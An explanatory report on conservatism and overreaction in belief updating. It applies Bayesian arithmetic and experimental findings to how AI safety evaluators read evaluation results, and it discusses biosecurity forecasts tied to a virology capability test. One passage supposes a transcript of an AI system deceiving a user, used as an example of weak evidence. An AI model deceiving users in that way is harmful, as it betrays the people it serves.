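# Conservatism and overreaction in how safety evaluators update on evaluation results

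## How to tell whether a belief moved too little or too much

In the psychology of judgment, conservatism is the tendency to revise a belief less than the evidence warrants, and overreaction is the tendency to revise it more. Researchers measure both against Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change an existing belief.

Both errors matter in AI safety because important decisions depend on how people interpret test results. Someone who moves too little on a bad result may release a dangerous model, and someone who moves too far may hold back a harmless one. Staff at AI developers decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards before release, outside auditors examine the same models, forecasters estimate how likely AI is to do certain things and what harm it may cause, and government officials decide whether to intervene. Their evidence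 comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do; from incidents, in which a system causes harm or nearly does; and from demonstrations, in which researchers show that a behavior is possible.

From here on, this report uses "conservative" in the psychologists' sense, to describe people whose estimates shift less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. Phillips and Edwards (1966) used the word this way in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. In his 1968 essay *Conservatism in human information processing*, Ward Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to move as far as one should have moved them. In safety work, the word usually means cautious. One developer's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, describes test thresholds set "conservatively to err on the side of safety". An official who barely changes their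 estimate after an alarming result is conservative in the psychologists' sense but not cautious.

### The correct size of an update

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

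Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 10% chance that their new model has some dangerous capability. They run a test that flags 80% of the models that have the capability and 20% of those that lack it, and it flags their model. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 20 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the capability and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 that lack it, so 80 of the 260 flags, or 31%, are correct.

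Many people expect a much higher number. A well-known puzzle has almost the same structure. In a city where 15% of cabs are green, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run was green. The correct probability that it was green is 41%. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) reports that when the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave people this puzzle, only about a tenth came close to 41%. The most common answer, given by 36%, was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the share of green cabs. This error of giving the prior too little weight when evidence arrives is called base-rate neglect.

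The size of an update in percentage points is a poor guide to whether it was correct, because the correct size depends heavily on the prior. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments), put it at 0.12%. If both groups saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the worried group should move to 50% and the skeptics to a little under 0.5%. The first update is 30 percentage points and the second is less than half a point, but both are correct. The skeptics would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the worried group's original 20%.

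In a separate tournament, reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters argued about existential threats for four months, and neither side materially changed the other's views. That could be conservatism on both sides, or each side could have heard arguments it had already taken into account, in which case it was right not to change its view.

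### Two weights, and how they hide each other

The economist David Grether proposed a way to describe departures from Bayes' rule that most later work has adopted. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, uses it to organize decades of experiments. Take logarithms, so that the multiplication becomes a sum, and let each term have its own weight:

log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

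Bayes' rule is the case where a and b are both 1. If a is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is. If b is below 1, the person treats the prior as less informative than it is, which is base-rate neglect. Giving a logarithm a weight of 0.5 is the same as taking the square root of the original number, so a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of 2, and prior odds of 1 to 9 have the effect of 1 to 3.

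The four combinations of weights below again start from the staff's 10% prior. If the test does not flag the model, the likelihood ratio is 20 / 80, or one quarter.

| Weight on evidence (a) | Weight on prior (b) | Belief after a flag | Belief after no flag | Average belief after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 7.7% | 21% |
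| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 14% | 21% |

Halving only the weight on the evidence gives 18% after a flag, which is plain conservatism. Halving only the weight on the prior gives 57%, which is plain overreaction. The person in the bottom row halves both weights and ends at 40%, above the correct 31%, because underweighting the low prior raises the belief more than underweighting the test lowers it. If the test does not flag the model, the same person goes from 10% up to 14%, so reassuring evidence has made them more worried. Benjamin and colleagues call this the extreme moderation effect and find signs of it in older laboratory data.

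"Underweights the evidence" and "moved too little" are different claims. Benjamin uses "underinference" for a weight a below 1 and reserves "conservatism" for one theory of why it happens. From here on, "conservatism" and "overreaction" describe the whole movement of a belief, whatever mix of weights produced it.

An analyst who ignores b, the weight on the prior, will misjudge a, the weight on the evidence. Suppose the analyst sees the staff member at 40%, assumes full weight on the prior, and solves for a. The result is about 1.3, which suggests the staff member overweighted the test, when the true value was 0.5. Benjamin and colleagues warn of this error when the prior and the evidence point in opposite directions, as they usually do when a test produces a surprising alarm. When they point the same way, the error reverses and the analyst finds more underweighting of evidence than there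 was.

So even when both weights are below 1, a person's final belief can be too low or too high. In experiments where participants reported a belief after every new sample, the pooled estimates are 0.53 for the evidence and 0.88 for the prior, which would put the staff member at 23%, too low. In experiments that presented the evidence in one batch and paid for accuracy, the pooled estimates are 0.38 for the evidence and 0.43 for the prior, which would give 40%, too high. These calculations are rough because the estimates average over very different problems, but they are a reason not to apply a general claim like "people underreact" directly from laboratory studies to a safety team.

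Experimenters can measure the two weights separately. If they set the prior at 50%, its log odds are zero and b, the weight on the prior, drops out, so any error must come from a, the weight on the evidence. If they show people evidence that favors neither side, only b affects the answer. Nobody can assign an auditor a prior of 50% about a real model, and one probability before the result and one after are not enough to calculate both weights.

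### A check that does not need the right answer

The worked example assumed that everyone knows the 80% and the 20%. In real evaluations, nobody knows these figures precisely, if at all. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) note in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that outside the laboratory, researchers often can observe neither what people believe nor what they ought to believe. For their evidence from betting and financial markets, they therefore used a property that rational beliefs must have regardless of the likelihood ratio.

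This is the martingale property: a rational person's belief today equals the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example, the test flags the model with probability 26%, counting true and false alarms together. A flag raises the belief to 31%, and no flag lowers it to 2.7%. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by 26% and 74%, is 10%, which is where the staff began. If they expected the test to leave them more worried on average, they would already have grounds to be more worried now. The last column of the table gives the same average for the other combinations of weights, and none of them is 10%. For people who neglect the prior, the average belief rises to 21%, and an analyst with enough cases could detect that drift without knowing how accurate the test was.

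Someone can still predict the direction of their next revision without violating this property. The staff should think it 74% likely that their worry will fall, but they should expect no net change on average, because the likelier move is small and the less likely one is large. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained in a 2023 essay that it follows that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability of something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. A person who gives AI catastrophe a 1% probability and fully expects the next few models to raise that to 5% is breaking this rule, and should already give it a higher probability.

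He allows for views on which worry should usually rise before it falls. If someone thinks human-level AI is 80% likely to arrive by some date, and that it carries a 5% risk of disaster if it does, their overall risk estimate is 4%. They can be 80% confident that this estimate will rise, but only to 5%. In the remaining cases it drops to zero.

Repeated swings are suspicious too. A reader's comment on the same essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, calculates the odds for someone who expects their estimate to move back and forth between 20% and 30%. The probability is at most two-thirds for each rise and seven-eighths for each fall, so ten full cycles have a probability below half a percent. Someone whose estimate swings this way with every week's news is almost certainly reacting to noise.

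*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the idea into a statistical test. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the source of the evidence, so a person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain. In the running example, both equal 0.015. For someone who gives the evidence full weight and the prior half weight, expected movement is 0.058, while expected uncertainty rises from 0.09 to about 0.12.

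Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who updated their probabilities on nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and forecasters whose probabilities moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Random error in the reported probabilities also adds movement, so it could also explain the excess. But Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the reports would have to scatter over a band nearly 50 percentage points wide to produce an excess of that size.

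The test has limits that matter for safety evidence. It cannot detect a person who ignores a result completely, because their beliefs look like those of a rational person who never heard about it. A single long record can show that someone's beliefs moved too much, but not that they moved too little. The test also requires many independent questions, since even a forecaster who updates correctly can be unlucky once. If a hundred forecasters all raise their estimates of AI progress in the same year, they are probably reacting to the same surprise, so their updates shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

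Conditional forecasts, which are probabilities stated in advance for the case that a given result occurs, can help show whether a belief moved too little or too much. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants look for questions, due to resolve by 2030, whose answers would shift their beliefs the most. If someone says "10% now, 31% if the test flags it", they imply a likelihood ratio of about 4, and others can later compare the stated update with the actual one. The martingale property also allows a check before the result is in. If the person gives a 26% probability of a flag, their forecast without a flag should be about 3%, so an answer of 8% would be inconsistent.

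### What can pass for a bias

A person's update may differ from the one an observer considers correct because the two may reasonably disagree about what the test can detect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a capability shown in testing is a lower bound, since the system may be able to do more outside the test. By contrast, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a 2026 international expert report's finding that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance, sometimes because test scores are inflated.

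An auditor who accepts the lower-bound argument might think the test catches only half of dangerous models, because testers often fail to draw out what a model can do, but flags just 5% of safe ones. For her, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 53%, while no flag lowers it only to 5.5%. To a colleague who believes the original figures of 80% and 20%, she overreacts to bad news and underreacts to good news, but her update is correct given her own figures. It is useful to ask whether she would have given the same figures before the test ran, because someone who discovers that a test is unreliable only after disliking its result has a weaker claim to good faith.

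Overlap between tests also makes updates harder to judge. Suppose a second test, with the same 80% and 20% rates, also flags the model. If the tests are independent, the staff can multiply by 4 again and reach 64%. If the second test merely repeats the first, it adds nothing and 31% is still correct. Most pairs lie somewhere between. Suppose that, among models the first test has already flagged, the second flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones. Its extra likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the right answer is 40%. Someone who says 64% in that case has double counted the shared evidence, though they may weigh any single test well. The correct answer of 40% will look conservative to a colleague who multiplied by 4 again.

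The most common confusion is probably between what people believe and what they do. A safeguard is worth having when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If the harm would cost 20 times as much as the safeguard, and the safeguard is sure to prevent it, the break-even probability is 1 in 20, or 5%. (If the safeguard works only half the time, it is 10%.) The staff in the example were at 10% before the test, so they should already have had a fully effective safeguard in place at this cost. If they adopt it after the flag, an outsider can't infer how far their belief moved, since the probability is then above 5% in every row of the table. A company that guards against a danger it thinks is probably not real isn't necessarily overreacting.

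When the test does not flag the model, the action is slightly more informative about how someone updated. Only the Bayesian, at 2.7%, falls below the threshold and drops the safeguard. The person who gives the evidence half its weight stops at 5.3% and keeps the safeguard, which looks like prudence to an observer.

Public statements are an even less direct guide to belief, because what a company can argue in public depends on what it can prove. Anthropic (2026) described an example when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. Its Claude models had come to succeed at most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic remained uncertain and put the safeguards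 in place as a precaution, but it wrote that this uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for urging the rest of the industry to act. Anyone estimating Anthropic's belief from its safeguards alone would have overestimated how high it thought the risk was.

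## What experiments found about when people underreact and overreact

### Poker chips and taxi cabs

Phillips and Edwards studied conservatism with bags of poker chips. In a version Edwards described in a 1968 essay, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter chooses a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants estimate the probability that the experimenter chose the mostly red bag.

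A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, so each red multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each blue multiplies them by 3/7 and cancels one red, which leaves four reds and a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴ = 2401/81, or about 30. Since the prior odds are 1 to 1, the correct probability is 97%. Most participants answered about 70%, which would be correct after a single red chip, so their log odds moved about a quarter as far as they should have.

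In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky identified base-rate neglect, which looks like the opposite error. In the cab puzzle, for example, the witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, but people who move from 15% to 80% treat it as though the ratio were about 23.

The two findings are compatible, though one suggests that people cling to their earlier beliefs and the other that they neglect them. The chip experiments started from a prior of 50%, where there is no base rate to neglect, while the cab puzzle starts from a low one. The same person can therefore underweight both the evidence and the prior, which fits the pooled estimates, where both weights are below 1. Benjamin concluded that people infer too little from evidence even when the sample is small. That left open whether and when people overrate the evidence itself.

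### Sample size and the reliability of the source

In 1992 Tversky and another psychologist, Dale Griffin, proposed that people focus on how extreme evidence looks (its "strength") and neglect how trustworthy it is (its "weight"). In the chip experiments, the share of red chips determines a sample's strength, and the number of draws determines its weight. Griffin and Tversky's "strength" is different from signal strength, which depends on the likelihood ratio and so takes both strength and weight into account.

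With the two bags above, the probability depends only on how many more reds than blues are drawn. Four reds in four draws, eight in 12 and 52 in 100 each give a surplus of four, so each justifies a probability of 97%. Someone who judges by the share of reds will update much more after the four draws than after the 100, because four out of four looks overwhelming and 52 out of 100 looks like chance.

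Augenblick and colleagues confirmed part of this with playing cards. Their participants reacted less to three cards than to a single card that carried the same total evidence, and the difference was about the same at every signal strength. The claim that people neglect sample size therefore has good support. The further claim that small, extreme samples cause overreaction is harder to reconcile with Benjamin's conclusion about small samples.

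People also have trouble combining separate tests. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) asked about a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the newborns who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests err independently, and one newborn tests positive on both. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 231 on test A and about 25 on test B. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by both ratios gives odds of about 58 to 1, or a 98.3% chance that the newborn has the trait.

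Common answers included 70%, the higher of the two figures, and 45%, their average. A person who averages would drop from 70% after the first alarm to 45% after the second. Test B is strong evidence for a trait this rare, even though four in five of its alarms are false.

Cade Massey and George Wu found in 2005 that people also neglect the system that produces the evidence, including how noisy the signals are and how often the underlying process changes. They had people watch a series of draws and judge whether the process behind them had changed. As Augenblick and colleagues summarize the result, people react too much to the signal itself and too little to the system it comes from. Massey and Wu called this system neglect.

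Suppose a process has a 2% chance of having changed, and a noisy signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 suggests that it has. The correct probability of a change is then 3%. If the process changes often, so that the chance is 20% beforehand, and the signal is precise, with a likelihood ratio of 9, the correct probability is 69%. Someone who responds mainly to the signal's message might say 30% both times, which is a large overreaction when the process is stable and the signal is noisy, and a large underreaction when the process changes often and the signal is precise.

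### Weak signals and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2025, offer a simpler account. Often a person can tell which way a piece of evidence points but not how much it should count. In their model, the person makes a rough estimate of the signal strength, knows that the estimate is rough, and therefore shades it toward some intermediate strength. That shading inflates weak evidence and deflates strong evidence. If S is the true signal strength, defined as the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, then on average

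perceived strength = k × S^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. The less precise the person's estimates, the lower β is. The error changes sign where perceived and true strength are equal, at S = k^(1/(1 − β)).

The first test had 500 participants, recruited online in 2021. A computer picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability and showed the participant one card from it. For example, if diamonds made up 80% of one deck and 20% of the other, a diamond had a likelihood ratio of 4. Across the decks used, a card's likelihood ratio ranged from barely above 1 to about 20. Participants could win a bonus for accurate answers.

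Almost everyone moved in the right direction. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The estimates were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β, and the error changed sign at a card that should have moved a person from 50% to 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The fitted equation gives these average responses:

| True likelihood ratio | Correct belief, starting from 50% | Likelihood ratio as perceived | Belief implied by the equation |
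|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 1.16 | 54% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 95% | 7.6 | 88% |

The result helps explain why earlier researchers had found so much conservatism, since they had barely tested the weak signals that people overreact to. Benjamin's survey covers about 500 experimental treatments, from 21 papers, in which people drew conclusions from signals of this kind. Augenblick and colleagues point out that where participants saw a single signal, it was always strong enough that it should have moved a person from 50% to at least 60%.

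The equation does not fully explain the poker chip result. The chips' likelihood ratio of 30 is slightly beyond the range tested with the cards. If the equation still holds there, people would treat that ratio as about 9 and answer 90%, but participants said 70%. They could have neglected sample size, which might account for the rest of the gap because the chips came as 12 separate draws.

A second card experiment in 2024, with another 500 people, set the prior at one quarter, one third or one half. The pattern was the same, and base-rate neglect was mild. The switch between overreaction and underreaction came at 68%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1.

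In the second, more natural setting, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans for the probability that a team would win a professional game, and asked again after each made or missed shot. They took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games. A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence about who will win than an early one. Fans gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and shots in the fourth quarter less than two-thirds of it. On average, they switched from overreaction to underreaction in the third quarter.

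The basketball estimates also suggest that no fixed likelihood ratio separates weak evidence from strong. With k at 0.40 and β at 0.41, the fans switch from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The card players would therefore give slightly too much weight to evidence with a ratio of 1.5, while the fans would give it clearly too little. This makes sense if people shade their estimates toward a strength that seems ordinary for that kind of evidence. It also means that nobody can use the figure of 1.8 from the card experiment to predict how an auditor will respond to a test of an AI system.

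The last two settings were markets. One data set covered about 260,000 sporting events on a betting exchange between 2006 and 2014, with more than five million transaction prices. The other covered options on the S&P 500 share index between 1996 and 2018, with 955 expiry dates. Augenblick and colleagues compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty fell. They used the time left before the outcome as a stand-in for signal strength, because news is usually more informative when less time is left.

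In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little at some point later. In basketball, the switch came near the end of the third quarter, as it had with the fans. In the options market, it came about ten trading days before expiry. The early excess movement in the sports markets was modest, about equivalent to a price rising three percentage points and falling back within one twenty-fourth of a game.

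### Complicated questions and attention

In the chip and card experiments, people chose between two possibilities. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, recruited 3,856 people to find out what happens when there are more than two. Participants saw a ball drawn from one of several bags and gave the probability that it came from each bag. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted. With three, most overreacted at every signal strength tested. The overreaction kept growing as the number of bags rose to 11.

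One explanation has two stages. First, people pay more attention to the possibility that the evidence fits best. For example, they overestimate how many Irish people have red hair because red hair is more common in Ireland than elsewhere. Second, they process the evidence imprecisely, which pulls their answers toward an even split among the possibilities. The first stage pushes toward overreaction and the second usually toward underreaction, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

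Adding bags can turn underreaction into overreaction. Suppose a person draws a red ball from one of several equally likely bags, in effect counts it three times, and then moves only 45% of the way from an even split to the resulting answer. With two bags that are 70% and 30% red, the person gives the redder bag a 69% probability, just under the correct 70%. If bags that are 40%, 50% and 60% red are added, the correct probability for the reddest bag falls to 28%, because the middle bags also produce plenty of red balls, but the person says 31%. The person updates the same way in both cases, but concentrating on the best-fitting bag causes a larger error when there are more bags to neglect.

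Ba and colleagues found that overreaction grew when they limited participants' attention. When they directed attention to a bag more or less at random, participants underreacted on average, even with five bags. Phillips and Edwards had found underreaction with ten bags of only two kinds, so extra bags probably matter only if people can tell them apart.

People's reactions also depended on which of the two bags was more likely from the start. They overreacted to a ball that pointed to the less likely bag and underreacted to one that pointed to the more likely bag. Some became less confident in the more likely bag after seeing a ball that supported it. Updates in the wrong direction were nearly three times as common after evidence for the more likely bag as after evidence against it.

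### Where the weak and strong pattern breaks down

Augenblick and colleagues limit their account to cases where people notice the evidence, know which way it points, can roughly judge its strength and realize that their judgment is rough. Someone who ignores weak evidence will underreact to it. Someone who can't tell whether a result is good or bad news will generally underreact too, because uncertainty about direction pulls the response toward zero.

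The economists Bastianello and Imas (2026) describe another exception in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*. Signal strength usually depends on several features of the evidence. If people neglect just one of them, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If they neglect several, insensitivity to one feature can make them too sensitive to another, and they may overreact to both weak and strong signals. Their experiments support this account.

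Suppose one bag of chips is 52% red and another is 48% red, so that each surplus red chip drawn has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.08. A surplus of four red chips justifies 58% confidence that they came from the redder bag, and a surplus of 20 justifies 83%. A person who treats every pair of bags as 70% and 30% red will be far too confident after a surplus of four. Even if this person also neglects sample size, and responds to a surplus of 20 as though it were five, their confidence will be 99%. Neglecting the composition of the bags makes each chip count for too much, whether the whole sample is weak or strong.

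Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), participants given the same information underreacted when they inferred the hidden state behind the signals and overreacted when they forecast future outcomes. By analogy, an evaluator might update too little on whether an AI system has a certain ability and too much on what the next system will score.

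In a 2025 summary of their work, Bastianello and Imas connect inference and forecasting by treating how long a change lasts and how far ahead people are forecasting as the counterparts of signal strength. This fits earlier forecasting studies that Augenblick and colleagues review, in which overreaction shrinks as changes become more lasting and often turns into underreaction when they are nearly permanent.

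These results are all averages, and individuals vary a lot. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tested for a range of updating errors in one experiment and found all of them, in combinations that differed from person to person. The main drivers included optimism, pessimism, and mistaken ideas about streaks. In the card experiments, people who answered more erratically or had less practice both overreacted and underreacted more strongly.

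Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found in a preregistered experiment that people who overestimate the accuracy of their beliefs update less. Higher costs of information also made participants less responsive. Overconfident specialists could therefore underreact even to evidence that is easy to read.

### Objections to the experiments

Critics of this research have long suspected that some of the apparent bias comes from how people report their beliefs. Participants may dislike giving extreme answers, so someone who feels almost certain might write 85%. Benjamin treats this aversion to extremes as one of three main theories of why people seem to infer too little. Another is that people apply Bayes' rule but have wrong ideas about samples, such as thinking that averages from large samples vary as much as averages from small ones. Outside the laboratory, a dislike of extreme answers affects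 only what people report, but mistaken ideas about samples would also affect their decisions.

Careless answers can produce a similar effect. If a quarter of participants don't understand the chip problem and answer 50% while everyone else correctly answers 97%, the average is 85%. The group looks slightly conservative, although most participants updated correctly and the rest did not update at all. Researchers who look only at averages cannot distinguish this from a bias that everyone shares.

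Neither point explains overreaction to weak evidence. When the prior is 50%, a pull toward the middle of the scale is a pull toward the prior, which would shrink every response. Careless answers might explain the overreaction, however. If a card justifies 51% and participants know that the answer is above 50%, they have far more room to err upward than downward. Augenblick and colleagues showed some participants a card that carried no information, and 96% of them answered exactly 50%, so people weren't changing their answers just because they had seen a card. The results were also similar with a prior of one third, which makes it less likely that participants were rounding to the next convenient number. These checks don't fully settle whether participants held imprecise beliefs or reported their beliefs imprecisely.

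The market data help because traders aren't answering a questionnaire and lose money when they are wrong. But prices combine the beliefs of many traders with their appetite for risk, and base-rate neglect can also make prices move too much. The reason to believe that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones is that the pattern appears in settings with different flaws.

Underreaction could be rational if participants distrust the experimenter. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10% chance that the card is meaningless, perhaps because the computer isn't drawing at random. The participant should then treat a stated likelihood ratio of 20 as 9.8 and a ratio of 4 as 3.3, while a ratio of 1.1 hardly changes. On these figures, modest distrust would explain most of the underreaction in the first card experiment. It cannot explain the overreaction, and it does not apply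 to betting markets, where prices also moved too little late in the game.

The same arithmetic applies to real tests. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a test is broken and just flags half of all models at random, the likelihood ratio of a flag cannot exceed 19, however accurate the test is when it works. The auditor is therefore right to discount a far larger figure reported by a developer, though the developer may think this stubborn.

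### Predictions for safety evidence

The experiments suggest that people will update too much on a single vivid demonstration when it is weak evidence. For example, a transcript might show an AI system deceiving a user once, after hundreds of attempts that the researchers don't report. It is obvious which way to update, and the behavior looks extreme, but the likelihood ratio is close to 1 if almost any system would eventually produce such a transcript. This prediction rests more on the weakness of the evidence than on its vividness. Benjamin notes that an early review found no strong evidence that vivid descriptions influence beliefs more. The prediction fails for demonstrations that settle a question. If people thought that no system could do something, one clear case may justify a very large update.

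These findings predict that evaluators will update too little on a large, decisive result. A trial with many participants and a moderate difference between groups can be much stronger evidence than a dramatic anecdote, but it looks less extreme, and people neglect sample size. Evaluators should also underreact to several independent alarms about a rare danger, especially if they average them. These habits could also distort which tests evaluators choose to run. When participants in an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues could pay for extra cards, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

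Some safety decisions depend on which of several capability levels a system has reached. The results of Ba and colleagues suggest that a high score will then draw too much attention to the highest level, and that people will overreact to it, though they would have underreacted if the question had been yes-or-no. A score that points to a middle level is less likely to have this effect, and in their experiments such signals could produce underreaction.

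Massey and Wu's work implies that people underreact when the world changes fast and the signal is precise. People used to slower change or noisier measurements will treat a real change as a probable fluke. Forecasts made in these conditions should lag behind events and be revised repeatedly in the same direction.

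## Biosecurity experts, a virology test and a laboratory trial

In two studies of biological risk, participants forecast how likely a large epidemic would be if a particular test or trial had a certain result. These conditional forecasts are a benchmark for later revisions, although they don't show what the right belief was.

### A test result that came years early

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute had asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then estimated this risk again under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do. In one scenario, an evaluation in early 2026 found that a model matched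 the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.5%.

The test's makers worked with 57 expert virologists to develop its 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The test matters for safety because troubleshooting normally takes experience, and a model that troubleshoots well might make up for an amateur's lack of it.

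The experts' answer moves the odds of an epidemic from 3:997 to 15:985, a likelihood ratio of about 5. They treated an early pass as about five times as likely with an epidemic coming in 2028 as without one. They presumably reasoned in part that capable models might help cause the epidemic, but the arithmetic is the same whether the evidence causes an event or only signals it.

Most participants did not expect a pass until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached the threshold by April 2025. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and that the forecasters didn't know a researcher at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, was already testing models for this ability. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the forecasts prompted the comparison with expert teams.

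The two risk figures pass a simple consistency check. By the martingale property, 0.3% must be the probability-weighted average of the risk with an early pass and the risk without one. If an early pass has a 10% probability, it contributes 0.15 percentage points (10% of 1.5%), which leaves a risk of 0.17% if no early pass occurs. At 20%, the early pass would account for the entire 0.3%, so 20% is the highest probability consistent with both figures. Forecasters who expected no pass until after 2030 probably gave an early pass a much lower probability.

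The 1.5% looks stranger given that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. A high score on a written test is worrying mainly because it makes that kind of practical help more likely, so it should raise the risk by less than the help itself would. Yet the experts' estimate for the test score was slightly higher. They also gave similar estimates for several other capabilities.

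Augenblick and colleagues' account predicts that people who know which way to update on a result, but not how far, will give answers that barely vary with the strength of the evidence. If this explains the experts' answers, they overrated the test score in advance, and 1.5% was too high a benchmark. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the medians come from 46 people and have wide margins of error, and because a model that passed the test might also help trained biologists, whom the influenza question leaves out.

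TIME combined the forecast with the test result under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline fairly summarized what the experts had said they would believe given such a result, but nobody had yet asked them what they believed after o3 passed.

### A second panel that started at 0.3%

Later in 2025 the institute surveyed another panel, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that this panel's median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3%, although the o3 result had been public for months. The estimate did not show the fivefold increase that the first panel had predicted, but this alone does not establish that experts ignored the result.

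Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The second panel's median is imprecise because its members disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 0.005% or less and a quarter giving 1% or more. But about three-quarters gave 1% or less, which would be unlikely if the typical view were 1.5%.

The panels also defined the outcome differently, but that difference makes the puzzle harder to explain. The second panel counted outbreaks, explicitly including accidents, that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and adding a second way to qualify can only raise the probability.

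A better objection is that the second panel had different members, and nobody had recorded their views before April 2025. The panel would also have reported 0.3% if its estimate had started at 0.06% and risen fivefold. Some members may not have heard about the o3 result, in which case their estimates can't show that they underreacted to it.

Safeguards could account for part of the difference. In the first study, the median expert's estimate for the influenza scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By mid-2025 Anthropic had added protections to a new model because of its biology abilities, but TIME noted that the law still did not require sellers to screen. Someone who expected that requirement before 2028 could reasonably have given an estimate near 0.4%,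 but anyone who didn't should have given a higher one.

Members of the second panel may also have decided that the test mattered less than people had thought. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives February 2024 as the date of the first model that beat the median expert virologist on the test, more than a year before anyone published the comparison. But the lack of an epidemic in the meantime is little reassurance, because a year without one would be 98.5% likely if the yearly risk were 1.5% and 99.7% likely if it were 0.3%.

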